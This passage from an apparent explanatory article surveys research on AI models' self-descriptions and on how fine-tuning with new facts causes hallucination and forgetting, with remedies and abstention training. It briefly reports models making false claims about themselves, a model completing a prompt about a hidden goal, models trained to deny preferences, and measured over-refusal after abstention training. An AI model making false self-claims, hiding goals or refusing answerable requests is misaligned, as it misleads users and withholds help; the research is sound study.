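| Which tasks do you prefer? | The model's own tendencies, or what people and earlier chatbots have written | Comparison with the choices it makes |
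| Do you have experiences? | What people and fictional AI systems have written, or a reply learned in fine-tuning | No accepted method |

When models have nothing specific to draw on, they often borrow from human characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business offered to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues count these as evidence that a model builds the Assistant out of the people in its pretraining text. For a tester, they are also confident false statements, much like an invented dissertation title.

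A model's answers can also draw on fiction about machines. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about keeping its secret goal hidden. The model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Because the opening words already implied a secret goal, the completion shows only which goal the model rated plausible for an AI character.

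A developer can supply the missing facts, though the format of the examples affects the result. When Kutasov and colleagues taught models about Claude's constitution, training on documents led to better recall and fewer invented answers than training on the same material rewritten as chats. They suggest that a chat example can teach both the fact and a habit of making up answers on that subject, which is the imitation argument applied to a model's knowledge of itself.

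### "The void" and the replies to it

In the essay *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the Assistant is an unusually empty character. A summary in *jan s shortform* gives the main steps:

1. A base model predicts text by inferring hidden properties of whoever or whatever produced it.
2. The first chat models had to continue the words of a helpful AI assistant, but their training text contained no data about such an assistant.
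3. Instructions and fine-tuning constrained the character only lightly. They asked for helpful and harmless answers and left the rest of it undefined.
4. People then wrote about how these chatbots behaved. Their descriptions entered the training text of later models and filled in part of the character.

The fourth step has some direct support. According to *What is the Base Model Simulation of Human AI-Assistant Conversation?*, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes produced text similar to transcripts published with a study of deceptive behaviour in AI. If such material shapes later models, warnings about dangerous AI may contribute to the behaviour they describe. nostalgebraist did not want people to stop discussing the risks, but thought developers should describe the character they want in equal detail.

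Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but not with this concern. He imagined a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of AI risk might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four. He argued that fine-tuning has a so much larger effect that it will determine which character the model adopts.

Another reader answered that fine-tuning can only choose between characters that behave differently during training. Many possible characters would give the same acceptable answers during training but act differently later, and pretraining text may determine which one the model ends up with. This seems the stronger argument for requests that fine-tuning did not cover, since no example has ruled out the wrong behaviour. The experiments have not settled the matter. In OpenAI's study, later RL affected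 distant behaviour more than the documents did, as Hubinger would expect, but in Anthropic's, the effect of the documents lasted through RL.

Others thought the essay gave too little weight to RL. One reader argued that chat models flatter users because human graders reward flattery, not because the character is empty. Another cited studies in which models flattered users before any RL and not much more afterwards. A third objected that those studies were too old to capture training directly for users' approval, which has become more common since 2024.

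In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) questioned the contrast between the Assistant and people. Improvising actors play several characters, and most people act differently depending on who they are with, so a character assembled from outside influences may not be unique to machines. Kind's reply weakens the essay's suggestion that the Assistant is uniquely hollow, but a model asked about its size may still have no information to draw on, whereas a person asked about their own childhood usually has memories.

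One reader proposed an experiment in training a model to act as a well-documented person, such as Abraham Lincoln, instead of an invented assistant. If an underspecified character causes the inconsistencies, the Lincoln model should have fewer of them. Later, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that the characters of chat models seemed to be getting less coherent even as the models became more capable. If that impression is right, better general ability alone does not make up for an underspecified character.

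### When an answer counts as arbitrary

An answer is arbitrary if it changes when something irrelevant to the question changes. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. Rewording the question can also expose arbitrary answers, including some that repetition misses.

Suppose a tester asks a model for its size in two ways, ten times each. To "How many parameters do you have?" it always answers 7 billion, and to "How big a model are you?" it always answers 70 billion. The semantic entropy is 0 for each wording, so both answers look settled. When the tester pools the 20 answers, the entropy is 0.69. The part due to the wording is

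D = SE(all answers together) − average SE for each wording

Here D is 0.69, the highest possible value for two wordings asked equally often. If the model had answered 7 billion half the time under both wordings, D would be 0 and the entropy within each wording would be 0.69. The answers would be just as arbitrary, but a tester could discover this by repeating a single wording. A tester should therefore look at both D and the within-wording entropy.

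Current models' answers about themselves can depend on how the question is worded. Kutasov and colleagues asked their models open-ended questions about values in two forms, "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". To a user talking to Claude these are the same question, but the answers differed in how well they matched the constitution. The gap remained when the fine-tuning data included high-quality answers about values, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The model had learned a description of Claude but did not always apply it to itself.

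Preferences can be more stable than this. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The researchers then paired each of five tasks the model preferred with each of five it avoided, and tested every pair with heads and tails both ways round, for 50 versions in all. The chat model consistently favoured the outcome it preferred. Swapping the sides would have cancelled out a bias towards the word "heads", so the preference depended on the tasks. The base model gave the two sides about equal probability, so the preference also appears to come from fine-tuning.

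A stable answer can still be false or uninformative. A researcher quoted by Understanding AI notes that developers train some assistants to deny having preferences, although the models seem to have them. Such a model may deny having preferences however the question is worded, while its choices contradict the denial. Marks and colleagues expect this training to do further harm, because a character who denies what it appears to have resembles one who is lying, and the model may generalise from that. Answers about experiences have no outside check, so a consistent reply may show only that the model has learned the reply well.

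## Choosing fine-tuning examples and adding new facts

If a model lacks a fact, such as its own size or the price of a company's product, a developer can add that fact to the fine-tuning data. Developers also add new facts unintentionally whenever an example answer contains one that the base model lacks. In both cases, the model may learn to guess when it lacks a fact, as the imitation argument predicts. It may also lose the ability to give some answers it previously got right, which is called factual forgetting.

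A tester can detect guessing by asking about facts that the base model lacks, and forgetting by asking questions that it used to get right. Most experiments on new facts in fine-tuning data have measured forgetting, even though their titles refer to hallucinations.

### New facts do their harm late in training

Gekhman and colleagues developed SliCK, which sorts facts by how reliably a model recalls them, for an experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-M on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, each with a different share of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other people, places and works, so the training examples could not supply the answers. With every set, the model had almost no chance of correctly answering test questions about facts it had never known, so differences in the scores came mostly from facts it had known.

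The researchers trained the model for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data. In the first 5 to 10 epochs, it learned most of the Known examples and only a few of the Unknown ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked at this point, then fell as it learned the remaining examples. After 50 epochs, it had memorized every example.

A larger share of Unknown examples lowered accuracy, but possibly only because the models had fewer Known examples to learn from. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, which ends training when accuracy peaks, the models had not yet learned the Unknown examples, and removing them made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, models that had learned the Unknown examples did clearly worse than models trained without them.

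A simple formula, fitted to the results from all the training sets, explains 86 percent of the variation in test accuracy:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.6 percent when the model has learned only the Known half. Once the model has learned the Unknown half as well, predicted accuracy falls by 8.3 × 0.5 to 36.4 percent. The measured scores for such a set were 43.0 percent with early stopping and 38.8 percent after 50 epochs. Both predictions were more than two points too low, but the predicted drop was almost exactly the size of the measured one.

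Unknown examples also made the model worse at seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For these questions, the coefficients were 3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Learning where unfamiliar places are can thus make a model slightly worse at recalling who founded a company.

### Examples that the model half knows

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether it is safest to train only on facts that the model always recalls. They used training sets of equal size, each drawn from a single SliCK category, plus one that kept the natural mix of categories. The table gives accuracy in percent.

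| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples, which the model recalled with some prompts but not others, gave the best overall result. It raised the model's accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions by about ten points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown ones. Apparently the model needs training on facts it recalls only some of the time. With early stopping, the natural mix of examples did just as well, so a developer does not have to build a training set from MaybeKnown facts alone.

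Forgetting can become severe. After 50 epochs on Unknown facts (the Unknown row), the model correctly answered only 55.8 percent of the questions that the base model had got right with every prompt.

These results come from one model and from questions with short answers. Sorting the facts required generating more than 15 million answers, and few developers would want to repeat that for every new base model.

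### Freezing part of the network

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models and looked for ways to prevent the loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Within two epochs it had learned the question format and answered 93 percent of the test questions correctly. As it learned the new facts, its accuracy fell to 78 percent. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the loss. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points lower with the new facts than without them.

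Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. The small model's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts, for example, fell from about 64 to 43 percent. But training the model only on HighlyKnown facts, with no new ones, also lowered its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, from about 16 to 5 percent. This is another reason not to restrict the data to the easiest facts.

Developers who want to teach a format or style, and do not need the model to learn facts from the examples, can freeze part of the network, leaving its parameters unchanged during fine-tuning. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and seems to store many facts. The table compares ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of facts.

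| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| A small set of added parameters (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All parameters, no new facts in the data | None | 95.8% |

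Training only the attention parts protected the old facts because the model hardly learned the new ones. It still learned the task, answering 94.6 percent of the known training questions correctly. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller pieces of the feed-forward parts, the results fell in between, and the model generally forgot more as it learned more. In the larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention parameters did not prevent forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one component of the attention parts.

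### Self-distillation

With self-distillation, a model can learn new facts and keep most of the old ones. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format. They froze a copy of it as the "teacher" and went on training the original, the "student", on the full mixture. The student's loss has two terms:

L = L_task + λ · KL(p, q)

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y)), summed over all possible next tokens y

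L_task is the usual loss for failing to reproduce the example answer. KL measures how far the student's probabilities q have moved from the teacher's probabilities p, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose an example states that an invented town is in Greece, while the teacher gives Italy a probability of 60 percent, Spain 30 and Greece 10. Two students both raise Greece to 50 percent. The first keeps Italy twice as probable as Spain, at 33 and 17 percent, while the second lowers Italy to 5 and raises Spain to 45. Both have learned the new fact equally well, but the penalty is about 0.37 for the first student and 1.21 for the second. Self-distillation therefore favours changes that add the new answer while preserving the relative probabilities of the others.

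With this penalty, the model lost only about 2 points from its peak and learned almost as many new facts. Methods that keep the parameters themselves close to their earlier values did much worse, leaving accuracy on the old facts between 80 and 83 percent. The penalty also worked when it covered only the 76 tokens to which the teacher assigned the highest probabilities, but it had no effect on forgetting when it covered 76 random tokens.

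Lists of separate facts are not typical fine-tuning data, so Kaplan and colleagues also used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general requests and answers. They measured recall with 229 questions about facts the base model had known. Ordinary SFT ended 7.4 points below the best score that any version reached during training, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. A language model compared each version's answers with reference answers and preferred the version's answers 50.5 percent of the time for ordinary SFT, 52.3 percent for self-distillation and 47.2 percent for attention-only training. The 7.4-point gap overstates the loss to a user of the finished model, because the base model had scored 82.0 percent on these questions and the model after ordinary SFT scored 79.5 percent, a difference of about six questions.

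### Why similar names cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss. The model might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. It might learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, as in the imitation argument. Or learning a fact about one name might disturb what the model has stored about similar names, an effect they call interference.

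To separate these explanations, they taught the model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model memorized all the new facts in both cases. After it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points for every number of facts tested, from a thousand to a million.

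Limited storage capacity cannot easily explain this, because a million facts about identifiers should take up about as much space as a million facts about name-like names such as Bergadena. The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing either one or two tokens in each name-like name with random tokens. They measured how similar each kind was to real cities in the base model's internal states, on a scale where 1 means identical.

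| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rose with similarity at every step. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels hardly changed the result. The model's internal states for real places also moved by about 11 percent when it learned about name-like places, compared with about 5 percent when it learned about identifiers. Self-distillation kept the movement at about 5 percent even with name-like places.

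Their theory treats the network as an associative memory, a store that it searches by similarity. The internal state for a name serves as a key, k, and each stored fact links a key to an answer. When training links a new key to an answer, it also changes the scores of answers for every old key that resembles the new one:

change in the score of answer y for an old name = η · a(y) · (k_new · k_old)

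Here η is the learning rate, a(y) is how strongly the training step favours answer y, and the product in brackets measures the similarity of the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan as well. The model forgets where Milan is when some other country's score overtakes Italy's. New facts with different answers push in different directions and partly cancel out, so the total disturbance grows roughly with the square root of their number:

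probability of forgetting ≈ g( m / (η · √(S / d)) )

In this formula, m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before fine-tuning, S is the sum of the squared similarities between the old key and all the new ones, d is the number of dimensions of a key, and g is a function that falls as the value in brackets rises. The formula explains the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts if their right answers start with a smaller lead. It may also explain why a penalty on the output works better than one on the parameters, since the interference acts on the scores of answers.

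The theory predicts which names will cause more forgetting, but not how much. With the measured similarities, the formula gives an S of about 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for ten thousand name-like names. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the names. Perhaps all names share some similarity that plays no part in recall. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, which is the safest way to read it.

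### How far this counts against the imitation argument

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that Unknown examples harm unrelated questions because the model learns to give answers that its knowledge does not support. The experiment with identifiers suggests this is probably not the main cause of forgetting. A million examples about unknown places should teach this habit thoroughly, whatever the places are called, but the model kept nearly all its old facts.

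The evidence for interference is not quite conclusive. A random identifier looks nothing like a place name, so the model may have learned a habit that it applies only to identifiers. The intermediate names do not rule this out, because the ones that caused more forgetting also looked more like real names. The movement of the internal states is more direct evidence, although it could accompany forgetting without causing it.

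The imitation argument mainly concerns facts that the model has never known, but Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that their models had known. They did not ask about further invented places, which would have shown whether the models had a habit of guessing. The evidence for such a habit comes from experiments like those of Kang and colleagues, and the results on forgetting do not weaken it. The same fine-tuning data can cause both forgetting and guessing, through different mechanisms.

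### When every fact of one kind is new

The share of new facts in a dataset can be a poor guide to how much damage they do. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of them through further pretraining, so they did not have to estimate which of these facts the model knew. They then used the biographies of half of these 2,000 people as known facts for fine-tuning and wrote the test questions about the other half.

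When the researchers replaced all the training facts of one type, such as universities, with facts about the unknown people, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other types and on questions about the real world. When they varied the number of new facts, accuracy declined slowly at first if known facts of the same type stayed in the data, but even a few new facts did severe damage if the known ones were removed. A company that adds a small set of examples about its products, all new to the model, may therefore do more harm than the size of the set suggests.

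Dang and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention. Models trained on new facts attended less to the person's name when they began an answer, and accuracy fell along with attention. Penalizing changes in the attention output reduced the damage. *PRISM* (2026) describes Ghosal and colleagues' related finding that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can make a model neglect cues about the particular subject and give generic, plausible answers. But weaker attention may be partly a symptom of the problem. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the feed-forward parts caused as much forgetting as training the whole model, although the attention parameters stayed the same.

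The damage spread more through shared wording than shared meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people and tested it on variants of those questions.

| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same question type | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
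| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

The order of the examples also made a large difference. In a method they call KnownPatch, the researchers trained a model first only on new facts and then on a small batch of known ones. When known facts made up 20 percent of the data, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts. The same examples in random order helped less. Even a batch of 5 percent produced a clear improvement.

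The final batch did not contain the test facts, yet accuracy recovered, even for types of fact the batch left out. The model must therefore still have stored many of the facts it seemed to have lost, so at least part of the damage was recall failure. Earlier work that *InstructReplay* (2026) cites also found that forgetting after fine-tuning often came from a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of ability. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that interference may block access to a fact without erasing it.

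### Making new facts usable

A model can reproduce a new fact in the form it saw in training and still be unable to use it. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) imitated a typical company project by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library the model had probably never encountered. About 80 percent of its answers to test questions were correct, and roughly half of those contained extra details. But the test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could do well by repeating memorized answers.

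The researchers then asked the model about 39 function and parameter names from the library. The purpose of 23 is clear from the name, as with "cancel_job". The model described 20 of these correctly, but only 3 of the other 16. For each name it had described correctly, the researchers described a task and asked which function performs it. The model named the right function for 9 of the 20 self-explanatory names and for none of the 3 others. When they offered it each of those 9 names among similar invented ones, it picked the right name only once, so it had mostly been working out what the functions do from their names.

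The model also invented abilities for the product. Asked whether Lamini could process audio and video, it answered yes, but according to the reference answer, the library was not designed for video. The test was small, and Porwal and colleagues trained for four epochs, with a number of trained parameters equal to only about 1 percent of the model's total. More data or fuller training might have given better results, but many companies work with about this much data.

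How a developer presents new facts can matter as much as how many there are. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the biographies and on questions about half the people, then tested it with questions about the other half. One version learned all the biographies before the questions, and another learned both together in random order. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the facts in the order they appeared in the biographies.

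| Fact | Biographies first, then questions | Biographies and questions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| All six | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Both versions could complete the biographies with at least 97 percent accuracy, so they had stored the facts equally well. But the version trained in two stages could not answer questions about many of them. It had learned each employer, for example, as the continuation of several earlier sentences about the person, and a short question lacks that context. The researchers found that its internal states for the biography and for the question differed much more than those of the mixed version. Blood type was an exception, probably because there are so few blood types that guesses are often right.

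An earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found an even larger gap, between 9.7 percent for two-stage training and 88.6 percent for mixed training. In the newer experiment, the mixed version received about 50 percent more training steps, which may explain some of its lead but is unlikely to explain all of it. Neither result shows how well the models kept their older knowledge.

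Chat models are usually trained on documents in pretraining and then on questions in fine-tuning, which resembles the less successful method. A developer who wants to add company documents should therefore mix them with questions about some of their contents, so that the model can learn to answer questions about the rest.

### Matching the answers to what the base model knows

Filtering by SliCK works on short questions, where each example contains one fact. A typical example answer contains many, and a developer who discards it because of one unknown detail also discards the rest. Becker and colleagues therefore rewrite the answers. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

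1. A stronger language model splits each example answer into single claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
2. The base model answers every question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions bring out an answer that supports it and no more than two bring out one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

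The rule accepts claims that the base model recalls only some of the time, which were the kind of example that helped most in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. For Qwen3-4B and 3,468 conversations, it kept 79 percent of the claims that required knowledge.

Becker and colleagues compared this method with others by asking the fine-tuned models for 500 biographies. This tests both harms at once, because the base model had learned a lot about some of the people and almost nothing about others.

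| Fine-tuning data | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Answers written by the base model | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Original answers without the claims that the base model found improbable | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Letting the base model write its own examples did not help, because it also makes things up. Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable biographies but refused half the requests and supplied only half as many true claims. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model invented facts. Removing improbable claims brought a smaller improvement with almost no loss of true ones, and may suit a product that has to answer most requests. Average scores on programming, mathematics and other general tests changed little, but the Recall Rewrite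 model refused 30 of 541 requests in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

### Choosing between the methods

If the model does not need new facts, the developer can filter or rewrite the examples, which is the only one of these methods that researchers have shown to reduce both guessing and forgetting. This takes a lot of computation, since SliCK needs 170 answers for each fact and Recall Rewrite needs ten for each claim, plus the work of the stronger model. Early stopping adds very little work and prevents most forgetting in simple cases. The developer needs a set of questions that the base model answers correctly, and has to test the model on them throughout training. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, because each can have a different best stopping point. Freezing parameters also adds little work,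 but the right ones to freeze depend on the model, and training only the attention parameters failed in the larger models.

If the model has to learn new facts, stopping early or freezing parameters defeats the purpose, and self-distillation is the best-supported choice. It requires a second copy of the model during training, but none of the original training data. Replay, the older remedy, mixes in examples from earlier training, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out may be unavailable. *RAFT* (2026) combines distillation with rewriting the example answers in the model's own style, on the theory that unfamiliar phrasing also forces large changes in the parameters. Adding a batch of known facts at the end of training takes little extra work. Nobody has yet tested all these measures together, or shown that self-distillation stops a model from guessing about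 things it never knew.

Retrieval from a searchable database is usually better than fine-tuning for prices, product details and other facts that change or must be exact, partly because the company can correct an error by editing a document. Becker and colleagues also recommend retrieval, or further pretraining, for new knowledge. A developer who fine-tunes anyway should test the model on questions that the base model could answer, on the new facts in wording not used in training, and on invented names that resemble those in the new facts.

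## Training a model to say that it does not know

However carefully a developer chooses fine-tuning examples, users will ask about things the model has never learned. "I don't know" examples can teach it to decline, provided that, as Kang and colleagues found, they match the gaps in the model's own knowledge. Most methods therefore follow the same steps:

1. The developer tests the model on questions with known answers to estimate which ones it can answer.
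2. For the others, the developer replaces the answer with "I don't know", adds a warning to it, or gives the example less weight.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the altered examples.
4. The developer tests it on new subjects, using both questions it could answer before and questions it could not.

The last step shows whether the model has learned to notice missing knowledge or only to decline certain kinds of question.

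### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to train models to say when they do not know. It had base models with 3 to 13 billion parameters answer each training question once. Each training example then contained the question, its correct answer, a question about whether the model was sure, and the reply "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not. A second version replaced the answers the model did not know with phrases such as "It is not known".

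One attempt is a weak test of whether a model knows an answer, so Zhang and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and marking as "unsure" the half of the questions with the most varied answers. The resulting models were generally better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They compared three ways of turning the results into training examples:

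- **Absolute:** If at least one of the ten answers was right, the example contains a right answer. Otherwise it contains an apology for not being able to answer.
- **Confidence:** The examples are the same, but the right answers begin with a statement of confidence based on how many of the ten were right.
- **Multisample:** All ten answers become examples, with an apology in place of each wrong one. A question that the model got right nine times gives nine answers and one refusal.

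Two scores measure the effect. Prudence is the share of questions the model now declines among those it could not answer correctly before or after training. Over-conservativeness is the share it now declines among those it used to answer correctly. The table gives both scores as percentages for TriviaQA and for a set of factual questions not used in training.

| Method | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness, TriviaQA | Prudence, new collection | Over-conservativeness, new collection |
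|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to decline in the prompt, no training | 33.8 | 12.5 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 31.0 | 9.8 |
| Confidence, in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 51.1 | 13.6 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 |

The model trained with Multisample was best at declining questions it could not answer, and it still did this well on the new collection. But on that collection it also declined almost a quarter of the questions it used to get right. Its ratings for helpfulness on other requests hardly changed.

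### Counting the correct answers lost

An example with invented counts shows how the scores work. A developer asks a model 1,000 questions before and after training it to abstain.

| | Right after training | Declined after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | 510 | 80 | 10 | 600 |
| **Wrong before training** | 10 | 250 | 140 | 400 |
| **Total** | 520 | 330 | 150 | 1,000 |

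Errors fall from 400 to 150, and the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly rises from 60 to 78 percent. But the model gives 80 fewer correct answers. Prudence is 250 / (250 + 140), or 64 percent, and over-conservativeness is 80 / 600, or 13 percent. The training avoids about three errors for each correct answer lost. Declining questions at random would avoid only two-thirds of an error (400 / 600) for each correct answer lost, so the model has learned something about which questions to decline.

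A model that learns to refuse can become more accurate on the questions it attempts while losing most of its correct answers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to replace unknown answers with refusals attempted only 9.6 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and got 46 percent of those right. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same model attempted every question and got 33 percent right. Correct answers therefore fell from 33 to about 4 percent of all questions, and errors fell from 67 to 5 percent. The model avoided 2.1 errors for each correct answer it lost, barely more than the 2.0 it would have avoided by declining at random. Many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses among four options, so the model lost less knowledge than the drop in correct answers implies. The 13-billion-parameter version also avoided 2.1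 errors per correct answer lost, compared with 1.3 for declining at random.

### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

Dividing questions into known and unknown ignores the many facts that a model recalls only some of the time. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) introduces knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which uses a graded score instead. The base model answers each question five times, each time after three different solved examples, and a second language model checks the answers. The knowledge score KS is the share that are right. With S = 5 samples, the weight of example i is

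w_i = (S · KS_i + 1) / (S + 1)

An example that the model never gets right has a weight of 1/6, one it gets right twice has 1/2, and one it always gets right has 1. The weights enter the usual loss for reproducing the example answers:

L = −(1/N) Σ w_i · (average log-probability of the tokens in answer i)

If the score is 0, the researchers also add a special "I don't know" token after the correct answer. The model learns to answer and then flag its answer as doubtful, and a product can show or hide the flag.

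They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and compared the method with R-Tuning, adapted to use the same flag.

| Test questions | Right answers flagged: R-Tuning | Right answers flagged: weighted | Wrong answers flagged: R-Tuning | Wrong answers flagged: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | 50.2% | 11.4% | 89.5% | 56.1% |
| Medical (MedQA) | 75.3% | 21.6% | 89.6% | 51.1% |
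| Science (SciQ) | 44.4% | 3.7% | 73.7% | 22.2% |

With the flags ignored, accuracy was within two points of ordinary SFT on all three sets. The weighted method gave far fewer false alarms than R-Tuning but missed more errors, including almost four-fifths of those on science questions. Part of the difference is that R-Tuning flags more answers, whether right or wrong. But the weights also help, since false alarms on the general questions rose from 11.4 to 22.3 percent when all examples had equal weight.

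Flagging an unknown answer in the training examples also worked better than replacing it with the flag. The model gave correct, unflagged answers to about 26 percent of the general questions when the flag followed the answer, and to 21.2 percent when the flag replaced it. Putting the flag before the answer raised false alarms to 26.8 percent, perhaps because the model had to judge an answer it had not yet written.

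Outside the training subjects, the results were mixed. On a set that included questions about made-up concepts, the weighted model flagged 67 percent of the unanswerable questions and 50 percent of the answerable ones. Some of the flags on answerable questions were justified, because the model often got those questions wrong. On SelfAware, which also has both kinds of question, it flagged 42 percent of the answerable questions but only 16 percent of the unanswerable ones. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions have no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. The training questions all had answers, so the model had learned to flag facts it lacked. This did not carry over to questions that nobody can answer.

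### Cutting or flagging claims in long answers

One of the long answers in LIMA's training data, about brain cells, cites "(Klämbt, 2009)", a reference the base model had probably never learned. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, propose two ways of handling such details, which they call UNIT. Both start by splitting each example answer into single claims and measuring how uncertain the base model is about each one. For every token x in a claim, they look at the other tokens the model might have written there and calculate

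CCP(x) = P(same meaning) / P(same meaning or contradiction)

uncertainty of a claim = 1 − the product of CCP(x) over its tokens

Suppose a model writes that a city has three million people, and in choosing the word "three" it gave "three" a probability of 50 percent, "two" 30 percent and "several" 20 percent. "Two" contradicts the claim, so it counts in the calculation. "Several" neither repeats nor contradicts the claim, so it is left out. CCP is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.625. If the model is certain of every other token, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.625, or 0.375.

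The most uncertain quarter of the claims count as unfamiliar. UNIT-cut removes these claims and has a language model rewrite the rest as a fluent answer. UNIT-ref leaves the answer unchanged and adds a "reflection" that lists the unfamiliar claims, or expresses general doubt if there are more than ten.

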